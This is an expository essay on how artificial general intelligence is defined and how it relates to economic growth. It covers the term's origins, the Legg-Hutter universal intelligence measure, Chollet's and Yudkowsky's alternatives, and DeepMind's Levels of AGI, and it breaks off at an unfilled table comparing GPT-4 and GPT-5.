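# Artificial General Intelligence and Economic Growth: Definitions, the Focus on Cognition, and Effects on Other Sectors

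## What the term means and why economic growth enters into it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that performs well across a very wide range of tasks. Several companies say they intend to build it. People who use the term disagree about how wide the range has to be, how good the performance has to be, and whether physical tasks count. One common description of AGI is a machine that can expertly pursue virtually any objective. But a society also gets better at pursuing virtually any objective when its economy grows, so it is not obvious what the term describes that "economic growth" does not.

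### Narrow and general AI

Narrow AI does one kind of thing. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played superb chess and could do nothing else. Winning at chess turned out to be weak evidence of ability at anything else, though people had once considered chess a good test of general intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter pointed out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that a machine can play chess mostly by brute force search, which means examining enormous numbers of possible moves.

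General AI has no undisputed example. The nearest familiar thing is a large language model such as the one behind ChatGPT. The same model can translate a letter, write a computer program and explain a tax rule, and nobody has to rebuild it in between. METR's *AGI*, a short overview by an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes how Google DeepMind researchers ranked such systems in 2023. They put ChatGPT on the lowest of five levels, "Emerging AGI", because it had some ability in a great many fields but fell below the median skilled human in most of them. (That was a ranking of the models of the time, and later ones are much stronger.)

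In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Ben Goertzel distinguishes how general an intelligence is from how skilled it is. Deep Blue was highly skilled but had no generality, while the chatbots of 2023 were roughly the opposite. On most accounts, AGI needs a lot of both.

An objective, or goal, is any state of affairs that someone can set an agent to bring about. A cognitive ability is a capacity to process information, such as reasoning, remembering, perceiving, learning or planning. Most objectives require more than cognitive ability. Building a bridge over a river requires calculations, but it also requires steel, cranes, a crew, money, and permission from whoever owns the riverbanks.

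### Where the term came from

The earliest use of "artificial general intelligence" that Goertzel knows of is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races. Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, wrote it for a conference on molecular nanotechnology in November 1997. Most of the paper concerns "assemblers", hypothetical machines that would build things molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves, and so could fill an arsenal in days. The paper discusses AI late, as a second source of the same danger.

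Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. They did not have to be conscious, resemble a brain, or have any competence the job didn't require. Gubrud cared that they could replace human brains in work such as running a mine or a factory, flying an airplane, or planning a battle.

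This definition has an economic basis. Gubrud argued that people, rather than materials or technology, determined the scale of industrial production and military operations in the 1990s. People need rest, make mistakes, and object to senseless wars. A machine that could replace them would not need twenty years of schooling, and its makers could produce copies "in numbers limited only by manufacturing capabilities". A country with such machines could fully automate its arms production. Gubrud also expected wage labour to stop being an organising principle of the world. The effect on total output was therefore part of the idea of AGI from the beginning, although Gubrud worried mostly about the output of weapons.

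The term spread from a different source. Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, and they could not find a title. They provisionally called it "Real AI", but Goertzel thought this too provocative because narrow AI is also real AI in its own way, as he explained in the MIRI interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). "Strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil used, implied that everybody else's AI was weak. Philosophers also already used it for a thesis about whether machines that behave as if they have minds really have them.

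Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions, and Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Peter Voss, an entrepreneur who contributed to the same effort, told an interviewer for Intel that he, Goertzel and Legg had settled on the phrase together. Gary Marcus also credits all three with coining it in *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

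Goertzel liked the new name partly because it recalled the "g factor", the general mental ability that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests. He also had doubts about it, writing that no real system will ever be totally general and that nobody has a fully clear idea of what "intelligence" means outside abstract mathematics. But the association with psychology lasted. Gubrud had come to AGI through industry and war, asking what could replace a worker, while Goertzel's circle asked what a mind can do. Much of the later argument over definitions is still between these two approaches.

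### No agreed definition

Nearly thirty years after Gubrud's paper, the field still has no accepted definition of AGI. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) treat AGI as a family of related concepts and list eight of them. Predictions differ greatly depending on which concept is used. In a 2023 survey that the study cites, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", roughly meaning machines that can do human work at least as well as people, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These forecasts are old, but the 69-year gap between two events that sound almost alike is informative. Part of the explanation may be that full automation also requires employers to put the machines to work.

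According to IEEE's overview *Artificial general intelligence*, there is also no agreed test for whether a system counts as AGI. Some researchers think the problem goes beyond wording. The psychologist Alison Gopnik says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that general intelligence does not exist, in machines or in people. In her view, different problems call for different abilities, and some of those abilities interfere with each other. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that the emphasis on AGI makes it harder for researchers to give well-founded answers about what their field should be for.

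Most of the definitions in use fall into three families:

- Goal-based definitions equate general intelligence with success at objectives across many environments, as in the measure of "universal intelligence" that Legg and Hutter proposed.
- Ability-based definitions equate it with a match for human cognitive abilities, or for the tasks that people use those abilities to perform.
- Economic definitions go by the paid work a system can do, the profit it earns or the growth it causes; the 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, belongs here with its phrase "most economically valuable work".

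Each family of definitions has supporters. *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025), a post on the physics blog 4 gravitons, compares AGI to the word processor, which never did everything a 1960s secretary did but did enough to change the job beyond recognition. On this view, AGI is simply a machine that people use instead of hiring somebody. Marcus calls definitions based on profit or job displacement "fundamentally misguided" and wants one that captures the flexibility of a human mind.

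The puzzle about growth arises when AGI is defined as the ability to pursue virtually any goal at an expert level. It is easy to adopt this definition without noticing. METR starts with a narrower one, under which AI can do nearly all work that isn't physical as well as an expert, even projects that last for months. When the overview turns to risks, however, it describes AGI as having an "expert-level ability to pursue arbitrary goals". This is a broader definition because some goals require physical work. A system that did all the office work for paving a road would leave the road unpaved unless it could also hire a crew or direct machines. Whether moving from the first definition to the second is harmless depends on how much of achieving goals consists of thinking.

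### Output, growth and productivity

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the standard measure of how much an economy produces. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles the American figures, and the glossary entry BEA's *Gross domestic product (GDP)* defines it as the value of the final goods and services produced within the country. The word "final" is there to prevent double counting. Suppose a farmer sells wheat to a miller for $1, the miller sells the flour to a baker for $2, and the baker sells the bread for $5. GDP goes up by $5 and not by $8, since the price of the bread already includes the flour and the wheat. Adding up what each of them contributed gives the same answer: 1 + 1 + 3 = 5. A third route is to add up who buys the final output:

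GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + (exports − imports)

Prices tend to rise, which would increase GDP even if nobody produced more. Economists therefore correct for inflation to get real GDP. The St. Louis Fed's *What Is GDP, and Why Is It Important?* (2019) notes that this is the figure that appears in news reports. Economic growth is the yearly percentage increase in real GDP.

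Productivity is output per unit of input, and the commonest version, labour productivity, is output per hour of work. The two are linked by a simple identity:

real GDP = hours worked × output per hour

If people work 1 percent more hours this year and produce 2 percent more in each hour, the economy grows by about 3 percent. Only the 2 percent is a rise in productivity, or output per hour. A country's economy can grow just by adding workers, and its average citizen may be no better off. Productivity growth compounds. At 2 percent a year, output per hour doubles in about 35 years, and at 10 percent it would double in a little over seven.

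### The puzzle

If a country's output per person doubles, it will be able to achieve almost any objective better than before, meaning faster, on a larger scale, or while giving up less of other things. The objectives could be as varied as treating a sick child, digging a tunnel, staging an opera, finding out what the rocks on Mars are made of, or winning a war. There are exceptions, such as having a beach to oneself, or being richer than neighbours who have also become richer. But the phrase "virtually any objective" allows a few exceptions for AGI too.

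Under the working definition, general intelligence is the capacity to achieve virtually any objective. Growth in output per person is an improvement in a society's capacity to do so, so progress toward AGI begins to look like the same thing as economic growth. The economist Robin Hanson came close to this idea in *The Betterness Explosion*, on Overcoming Bias. Vinding (2020) did too in *When Machines Improve Machines*, which treats the question of whether "intelligence" can explode as basically the question of whether the economy can.

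A society with Gubrud's assemblers and little or no AI could pursue most material objectives far better than any society has yet. Gubrud expected such a society to face much the same upheavals as one with advanced AI. Yet nobody would call an assembler an artificial general intelligence. People who use the term must therefore mean something narrower than the ability to achieve objectives, and cognition is the natural candidate.

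Human history suggests the same distinction. Schoolchildren now learn programming and calculus, which people a few hundred years ago could not do. The cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan told Scientific American that this does not make them more intelligent than the adults of the past. He attributed the difference to accumulated knowledge and changes in what is taught. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018), a paper in the futures studies journal *Foresight*, distinguishes "intelligence", an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", the more general ability to solve problems, including with tools and other artifacts.

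Whether that distinction removes the puzzle depends on three further questions. One is what AGI means. The puzzle is strongest if AGI means success at objectives, and it hardly arises if AGI means a human-like profile of memory, reasoning and perception.

Another question is whether AI research aims only at cognition. If it does, AGI covers only one part of what economic growth improves, and the two concepts differ. They are closer if researchers also want to develop robots, laboratories and whatever else is needed to carry out a plan.

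The last is how far gains in cognition carry over to other sectors, such as farming, building or nursing. Gubrud's view that people are what limits production implies a very large effect, since cheap substitutes for human brains would ease that limit in nearly every sector at once. AGI and growth would still be different ideas, but in practice it would be hard to have AGI without a great deal of growth. Where land, energy, materials or legal permission are scarce, better thinking helps only to the extent that it lets people use less of them or get more.

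## Defining intelligence by success at goals

The working definition of AGI is a machine that can expertly pursue virtually any objective. People can interpret each part more or less strictly, and on the strictest interpretation nothing could qualify.

### What the definition requires

"Expertly" is usually defined by comparison with humans. The machine has to do as well as, say, the top tenth of skilled adults. This standard works for tax returns, because there are plenty of accountants to compare with. It works less well for chess, because many people consider Magnus Carlsen the greatest player of all time, yet it is not particularly hard to write a program that plays much better. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) concludes that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. A machine at his level would be an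 expert compared with humans but weak compared with other chess programs. The human standard also can't be applied to objectives that have no experts, such as building a city on Mars.

To "pursue" an objective, a system has to do more than answer questions. It has to act, see what happens and adjust, possibly for months. A system might explain perfectly how to open a restaurant but be unable to open one. Legg and Hutter make a similar point in *Universal Intelligence* about the C-Test, an intelligence test made of letter puzzles (after a, d, g, j comes m). They admire the test but object that the subject only watches and predicts, whereas success in the real world requires being "more than an insightful spectator".

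Skill at planning isn't enough to achieve many goals either. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), a forum post about Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, distinguishes skill at prediction and planning from the ability to do most cognitive tasks that people can do. A machine that could only predict and plan might be unable to write well or persuade people, and many plans depend on those abilities.

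Pursuing an objective well is also different from achieving it. Legg and Hutter imagine a game in which a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note any sensible player says yes, but this time the questioner pulls out a gun and shoots the player. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might have said no and lived. Legg and Hutter still count the sensible player as more intelligent, because intelligence means choosing what is likely to work given what one knows. GDP, by contrast, measures what people actually produce, whether through skill or luck.

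"Virtually any" has to exclude at least the objectives that no machine could achieve. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, points out that a broad enough class of tasks includes the halting problem, which is to work out for every possible program whether it will ever stop running. No program can do this, so failing at it shouldn't disqualify a machine from being an AGI. It is less clear which other failures are acceptable. The share of objectives a machine achieves is not a useful measure, because there are infinitely many possible objectives and almost all of them, such as putting 4,000 pebbles in one particular order, are of no interest to anyone. A machine that failed at one objective in a thousand would be impressive if the failures were all pebble patterns, but much less so if they were cooking, driving and looking after children. "Virtually any" therefore means little unless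 the definition also specifies how much each objective counts.

Legg and Hutter's agent learns its objective through rewards, as a dog does in training, because explaining the objective in words would work only with agents that understand language. The reward is a number that shows how good the agent's current situation is, and the agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can. Whoever sets up the situation decides what earns the reward.

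Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, objects that defining intelligence by success at goals fits some systems poorly. A program that generates pictures, for example, often has no obvious environment, goal or reward. Ng would define intelligence as the ability to produce new examples of a concept from existing ones, such as drawings that judges cannot tell from real Studio Ghibli frames. Ng treats reward-seeking as one facet of this broader definition. The objection seems minor, since the person who asks for the picture has a goal and their satisfaction could serve as the reward, but it does show that the goal may belong to the user rather than the machine.

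### The universal intelligence measure

In words, Legg and Hutter define intelligence as how well an agent can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *Universal Intelligence* turns this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π (pi) is the agent. Formally it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action. What goes on inside the agent makes no difference.
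- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives the probabilities of what the agent will observe next and how much reward it will get. The goal is part of the environment. Chess with a reward for winning and chess with a reward for losing are two different environments.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
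- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a tiny program can print it. A trillion random digits almost certainly have no short program.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts 1,024 times less.
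- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence, the weighted total of its expected rewards.

The paper illustrates V with a game in which an agent repeatedly guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and no heads or two heads a quarter of the time each. If we scale the rewards so that winning every round would total 1, an agent that always guesses "one" has an expected reward of 0.5, and an agent that always guesses "two" has 0.25. A cleverer agent would keep a tally and change its guess if the coins were biased. It would do no better than the first agent with fair coins, but it would do better in other environments.

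Legg and Hutter limit total reward to 1 so that they don't have to choose how much future rewards count. That choice can determine which agent is better. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another spends 80 rounds exploring, at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds it trails by 900 to 936. The limit requires each environment to build the preference between earlier and later rewards into the rewards themselves.

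There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give the simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on it too. For example, the natural continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives those four numbers and then continues with 58.

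Deep Blue scores poorly on this measure because chess is only one fairly complex environment with a small weight, and the machine gets little reward in any other. A very simple program that records which actions have brought reward, and usually repeats them, scores higher. A theoretical agent called AIXI scores highest. It considers every environment that might have produced its experience so far and takes the action with the best expected result. No computer could run AIXI, because no program can calculate K in general. The same problem makes the measure hard to use as a test. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that a computer can only approach the true value in the limit.

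### How the weights decide the ranking

Suppose there were only three environments, A, B and C, whose shortest descriptions take 1, 2 and 3 bits, so their weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. A specialist scores a perfect 1 in A and 0.2 in B and C. A generalist scores 0.6 in all three.

Specialist: (0.5 × 1) + (0.25 × 0.2) + (0.125 × 0.2) = 0.575

Generalist: (0.5 × 0.6) + (0.25 × 0.6) + (0.125 × 0.6) = 0.525

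The specialist wins, which is a strange result for a measure of general intelligence. If A takes 3 bits to describe and C takes 1, the weights are reversed and so is the ranking:

| | A | B | C | Total with weights 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | Total with weights 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.575 | 0.275 |
| Generalist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.525 | 0.525 |

The choice of reference machine, roughly the programming language used to write the descriptions, could change their lengths even though neither agent has changed. In a language with a built-in command for chess, chess is a very simple environment.

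The choice of machine matters in the intelligence formula because K is in the exponent. A difference of ten bits can change a weight by a factor of 1,024, and in the example above a difference of two bits reversed the ranking. For many other purposes the choice is harmless. Any such machine can imitate any other with a fixed translation program, so switching machines changes K by no more than the length of that program, and a few hundred bits hardly matter when the thing described is millions of bits long.

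In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show how heavily the Legg-Hutter intelligence measure can depend on the choice of reference machine. For any strategy that a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, they construct a machine that puts most of the weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows that strategy, but gives it zero reward forever once it deviates. Measured with that machine, the strategy scores as close to the maximum as one likes. They also show that an AIXI built around a badly chosen machine can score close to the minimum on an ordinary one. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

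These reference machines are contrived. Legg and Hutter had already admitted that the ranking of agents can depend on the machine, but they expected the choice among simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. They may be right, but nobody has a satisfactory account of which machines are the natural ones. One could require a short translation to and from some standard machine, but, as Leike and Hutter point out, somebody would have to choose the standard.

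Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives a more everyday example of the problem. AIXI would start with no knowledge of Earth, so nobody would want to ride in a car it was driving. Google's driving software would drive much better but do worse in environments unrelated to driving. Which of the two is more intelligent depends on how much weight the definition gives to driving.

One can keep the verbal definition and drop these weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This seems right for defining AGI. Simplicity may be a good guide to what sort of world an agent is in, but it is a poor guide to which goals matter. A very short program can describe a game that rewards the player for alternating between two buttons. Curing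 malaria would take far longer to describe, but hardly anyone thinks it should therefore count for less. If the weights are supposed to reflect what people want, economists already widely use prices for that purpose.

### Dividing by resources

The formula does not include the resources a system uses. Legg and Hutter accept that an absurdly large table of precomputed answers would be highly intelligent if it worked in enough environments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a different standard in *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (2008). He defines optimization as steering the world towards outcomes that rank high in the system's preferences, and measures its power by how rare such outcomes are. If only one possible outcome in 1,024 is at least as good as what the system achieved, that is 10 bits of optimization, because 2^10 = 1,024. "Cross-domain" means that the system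 can do this in many kinds of situation, and "efficient" means that its optimization power is divided by the resources it used.

Dividing by the resources used keeps a system from being rated as more intelligent merely because it is large or took a long time. In a follow-up post, *Economic Definition of Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that natural selection should rate as less intelligent than people, because it had 3.85 billion years and human engineers with as much time and as many experiments would have produced far better designs.

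Counting bits gives odd results, as a commenter on the same post showed. Suppose a program must output 10 million binary digits with no two adjacent digits different. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits. Producing a 10-million-digit music file that sounds nice counts as fewer bits because many more files qualify, yet it is plainly harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because people instantly see a short program that solves it. Someone trying strings at random would find it harder than the music task.

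Yudkowsky concedes that dividing by resources is also crude. If one mind gets 40 bits of optimization from a trillion computing steps and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, the ratios are equal, but the second mind is probably better designed. Yudkowsky suggests that it may only be possible to rank minds that use the same resources. Legg and Hutter would leave efficiency out of the definition. They say a rat with human-level abilities would be astonishing, but we wouldn't call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

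The choice of definition matters for the comparison with economic growth. Suppose a construction company doubles its workers and tools and builds twice as many houses. Its output has doubled, so it has become better at achieving its goal, but its productivity, or efficiency, hasn't changed because it still builds the same number of houses per worker and tool. Robin Hanson noticed the resemblance to intelligence and asked whether economists, who spend much of their time measuring productivity, might be able to help measure intelligence.

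Yudkowsky answered that economists can add up different inputs and outputs only because markets have already priced them, and somebody has to do that valuing: "A society with stupid hedge funds ends up with stupid valuations." This is a fair objection to using prices to measure intelligence, but it doesn't show that efficient optimization and productivity are very different ideas. Dividing optimization by the resources used makes intelligence comparable to output per unit of input rather than to total output.

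### Dividing by experience

François Chollet, an AI researcher, takes a different approach in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet defines the intelligence of a system as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over some range of tasks, taking into account what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from what it had met before. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) puts the idea roughly as a fraction:

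intelligence = speed of acquiring skills ÷ experience, knowledge and built-in structure needed

If two people start out knowing equally little about a card game, and one plays it well after five rounds while the other needs five hundred, the first is more intelligent by this definition, even if they end up equally good. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence because, Chollet argues, a system with unlimited prior knowledge or practice can be highly skilled at any number of tasks and still be unable to handle anything new.

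Legg and Hutter's formula partly accounts for learning speed, because an agent that learns slowly misses rewards in the meantime. But an agent that knows the right answers from the start scores higher still, whereas Chollet's definition discounts such prior knowledge. Ng treats learning as a capability separate from intelligence. If a language model answered every question in some field correctly, Ng would call it intelligent in that field, even if its makers had frozen its internal settings so that it could no longer learn.

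Chollet's definition is the furthest of these from economic growth. A rich country is good at achieving its objectives largely because of things it has accumulated, such as roads, machines, textbooks and trained staff. Most of these belong in the denominator of Chollet's measure, so a country could grow much richer without becoming more intelligent. However, his definition is also some way from the working definition of AGI. A machine that could learn anything in an afternoon, but had not yet learned anything, could not expertly pursue any objective until it had learned how.

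### The no-free-lunch objection

Some critics argue that no system can be good at everything. They rely on the "no free lunch" theorems, mathematical results that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Roughly, every method does equally well on average across all possible problems, if each problem gets the same weight.

For example, a program might see two binary digits and have to guess the third. Each pair begins two of the eight possible three-digit strings, one ending in 0 and the other in 1. Any rule for guessing is therefore right for exactly four of the eight strings, so "the pattern will continue" is no better than "the pattern will break".

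Legg and Hutter reply that they don't give all environments the same weight. Simpler environments count for more, and patterns that continue are simpler to describe than patterns that break at random, so a program that predicts that patterns will continue scores higher. The real world has plenty of regularities, and any system that exploits them can beat guesswork on a great many tasks. This reply succeeds against the claim that general intelligence is impossible, but the measure again depends heavily on the choice of weights. Majumdar makes this point when arguing that learning always depends on assumptions about which tasks will come up.

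Goldfeder and colleagues base another version of the objection on energy. A system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each one, so a specialist should do better. This assumes that the system needs separate energy for each task, but one skill can serve many tasks. Learning to read, for example, helps with tax law, cookery and chemistry. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that tasks with a shared structure can help each other, but add that unrelated tasks can compete for a model's capacity and reduce its performance.

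They also call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible, since no finite system could perform well in every computable environment. That is a good reason not to require a near-perfect score, but not a reason to reject the scale. Miles per hour is a useful unit even though cars can't reach the speed of light. The objection is stronger against the working definition of AGI, because that definition sets a threshold. If "virtually any objective" means nearly all computable tasks with equal weight, no system will ever meet it.

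They advise building specialised AI systems. They argue that an AI that folds proteins shouldn't also fold laundry, and they cite AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of what focusing on one problem can achieve. They allow an exception for a general system that contains specialised parts. This exception is very large under a goal-based definition, because only results count. A general system that runs AlphaFold whenever somebody asks about a protein does as well on proteins as AlphaFold.

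### Whether people are general

Goldfeder and colleagues also deny that human intelligence is general. In their view, evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, such as walking and seeing, and people mistake this for generality because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. People are worse at chess than computers and worse at echolocation than bats. On this view, a definition of AGI that uses humans as its model of generality is inconsistent.

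Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. Given enough time, memory and data, they say, a brain could learn anything a computer can compute, and in that sense brains are "extremely general". Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

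Both claims can be true because they concern different sets of tasks. People can perform almost none of the functions that a mathematician could define, but they can achieve a large share of the goals that people actually have. This is partly because people seldom adopt goals they can't imagine achieving.

How general human intelligence looks also depends on whether tools count. Somebody with a chess program on a phone can beat Magnus Carlsen, and a ship's crew can echolocate with sonar. People look fairly specialised if only the unaided brain counts. Including their equipment makes them look much more general, but that generality comes partly from the engineers, factories and shops that supplied the equipment.

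In place of AGI, Goldfeder and colleagues propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", or SAI. Such a system could adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they cannot. SAI is measured by how quickly it learns new skills. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's definition, but SAI does not use human performance as the benchmark. The word "useful" excludes infinitely many pointless tasks, so this definition also needs a way to decide which objectives matter. They leave the meaning of "useful" open, but suggest economic value and agreement within society as candidates.

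Majumdar draws a more radical conclusion from the same difficulty. *The Relativity of AGI* treats "this system is an AGI" as an incomplete statement, like "this town is to the north". To complete it, one has to specify a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, how to score performance, and the system's budget of computing, time and other resources. Majumdar then lists nine conditions the system must meet relative to those choices, including breadth, the ability to transfer what it has learned, and reliability when tasks change slightly.

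The basic point is hard to dispute. In the worked example, the specialist is excellent if environment A comes up every time and poor if it never does. One way to compare agents without choosing frequencies is to look at their worst results. Majumdar proves that if an opponent picks the frequencies, an agent's average falls to its score on its worst task. That score is 0.2 for the specialist and 0.6 for the generalist, so the generalist is more general in this sense. But adding one impossible task to the list lowers both scores to zero.

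Some of the paper's other claims go further than its proofs. Majumdar says that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can stop a system from qualifying as an AGI, but the proof works only if the change is larger than the failure rate the definition allows. If the definition allows a 5 percent failure rate and a system currently never fails, moving 1 percent of the weight to tasks it can't do would raise its failure rate to only 1 percent. A tiny change could disqualify only a system that was already close to the limit.

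Majumdar also argues that no program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether that system is an AGI, even if the program is examining itself. Although this rules out a perfect test, people can still try a system on a large sample of tasks and estimate how often it succeeds, which is how they judge most software and most employees.

### Firms and societies

A goal-based definition of intelligence can apply to things that nobody had in mind when writing it. Legg and Hutter place no limits on what is inside the agent, so their formula applies to "any system that is able to receive and generate information" in order to achieve goals. A company is such a system. It takes in orders, prices and complaints, it sends out instructions and payments, and its profit is very much like a reward. Ng says outright that a company expresses intelligence when it keeps creating new products under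 the same brand and adapting to the market.

A large company can pursue a much wider range of goals than any one of its employees, and it can hire experts to pursue them well. A whole society can do still more. If intelligence is defined only by success at goals, then general intelligence has existed for centuries and has grown along with the economy.

The formula is narrower than the verbal definition. If a building company buys a crane, it can put up taller buildings, so in ordinary language its ability to achieve goals has improved. In Legg and Hutter's framework, however, an agent is only a rule for choosing the next signal to send. The crane responds to those signals, so it belongs to the environment. The company is no more intelligent than before, but it is now in an environment where the same instructions produce taller buildings. Yudkowsky similarly avoids counting a lack of equipment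 against a mind when he writes that a system should not count as very intelligent if making a wooden wagon would be beyond it "even if it wanted to, and had hands".

That excludes steel and cranes from the definition, but not the company. Its engineers, computers, files and meetings help determine which instructions it sends, so they are part of the agent. If the company hires a hundred good engineers or stops losing its records, its universal intelligence can rise even though nobody there has become any cleverer. Much of economic growth consists of improvements like these.

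Yudkowsky's and Chollet's definitions don't exclude companies either, since a company can achieve more or less with its resources and can learn a new line of business quickly or slowly. The working definition requires AGI to be a machine, which rules out today's companies because people work in them. It would not rule out a company in which programs did all the work staff do now. A test based only on results could not show whether such a company succeeded because of its programs or because of its cranes, patents and money.

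## Defining AGI by human cognitive abilities

Ability-based definitions compare machines with people on cognition alone, so physical abilities such as a crane's lifting power don't count. A machine can meet such a definition even if it never achieves anything in the world. People are a convenient standard because researchers can give a person and a machine the same test and compare their scores. It is harder to decide which people to test and how to determine from many scores whether a machine qualifies as AGI.

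### Levels of AGI

The best-known scheme comes from Google DeepMind's position paper *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). It rates AI systems on performance, meaning how well they do a task compared with people, and on generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks they can do at that standard.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT in 2023 |
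| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

The September 2025 revision of "Levels of AGI" lists no general systems above level 1. It describes "Competent AGI" as the level closest to what many earlier writers meant by AGI.

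The percentiles refer to people who have the skill in question. Comparing a machine with all adults would be too easy a test, because most adults can't play the violin, for example, and a machine could play better than they do but worse than any violinist. For English writing, Morris and colleagues would compare a machine only with people who are literate and fluent in English.

A Competent AGI must do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks or specify what share counts as "most". They expect the share to be very high but probably below 100 percent, because people also fail at plenty of tasks and still count as generally intelligent. They say the tasks should be ones people value, even if only for social or artistic reasons, and should include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. A system doesn't need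 to perform physical tasks, although a robot body would make it more general.

A system qualifies if it can do the tasks, even if nobody uses it for them. If the law stopped AI from practising medicine, a machine that could do a doctor's thinking would keep its rating. An AGI could therefore exist for years without adding much to GDP. Clumsy design can also limit what people get from a system, though less severely. Morris and colleagues rated the picture generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw, but they thought it might be only Competent in practice because most users couldn't word their requests well enough.

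The scheme has five levels of performance but only two of generality. It classes both AlphaGo, which plays only go, and its successor AlphaZero, which also plays chess and shogi, as narrow. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) replaces the division between narrow and general with five grades. The grades depend on how broad a range of tasks an agent has mastered, according to *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate such systems. With grades, people can agree that one system is more general than another without agreeing on where AGI begins. But someone still has to decide how to divide up the tasks. For example, chess could be counted as a single task, or its openings and endgames could be counted separately.

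Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also note that a general technology transforms society only if it keeps improving, spreads through the economy and leads to further inventions that complement it.

### Ten abilities from psychology

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) try to supply the task list that Morris and colleagues left open. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They base their list of those abilities on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which they call the most empirically validated model of human intelligence.

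Psychologists developed this theory by giving people many different tests and using a statistical method called factor analysis to find which scores go together. People who do well on one vocabulary test usually do well on another, for example, so the two tests probably measure something in common. The theory has three layers, with dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, fewer broad abilities in the middle, and the g factor at the top. One standard version has 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones and derived ten from the rest.

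Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points out of 100, and a system needs all 100 to be an AGI. The table gives a typical task for each and the scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability | Typical task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
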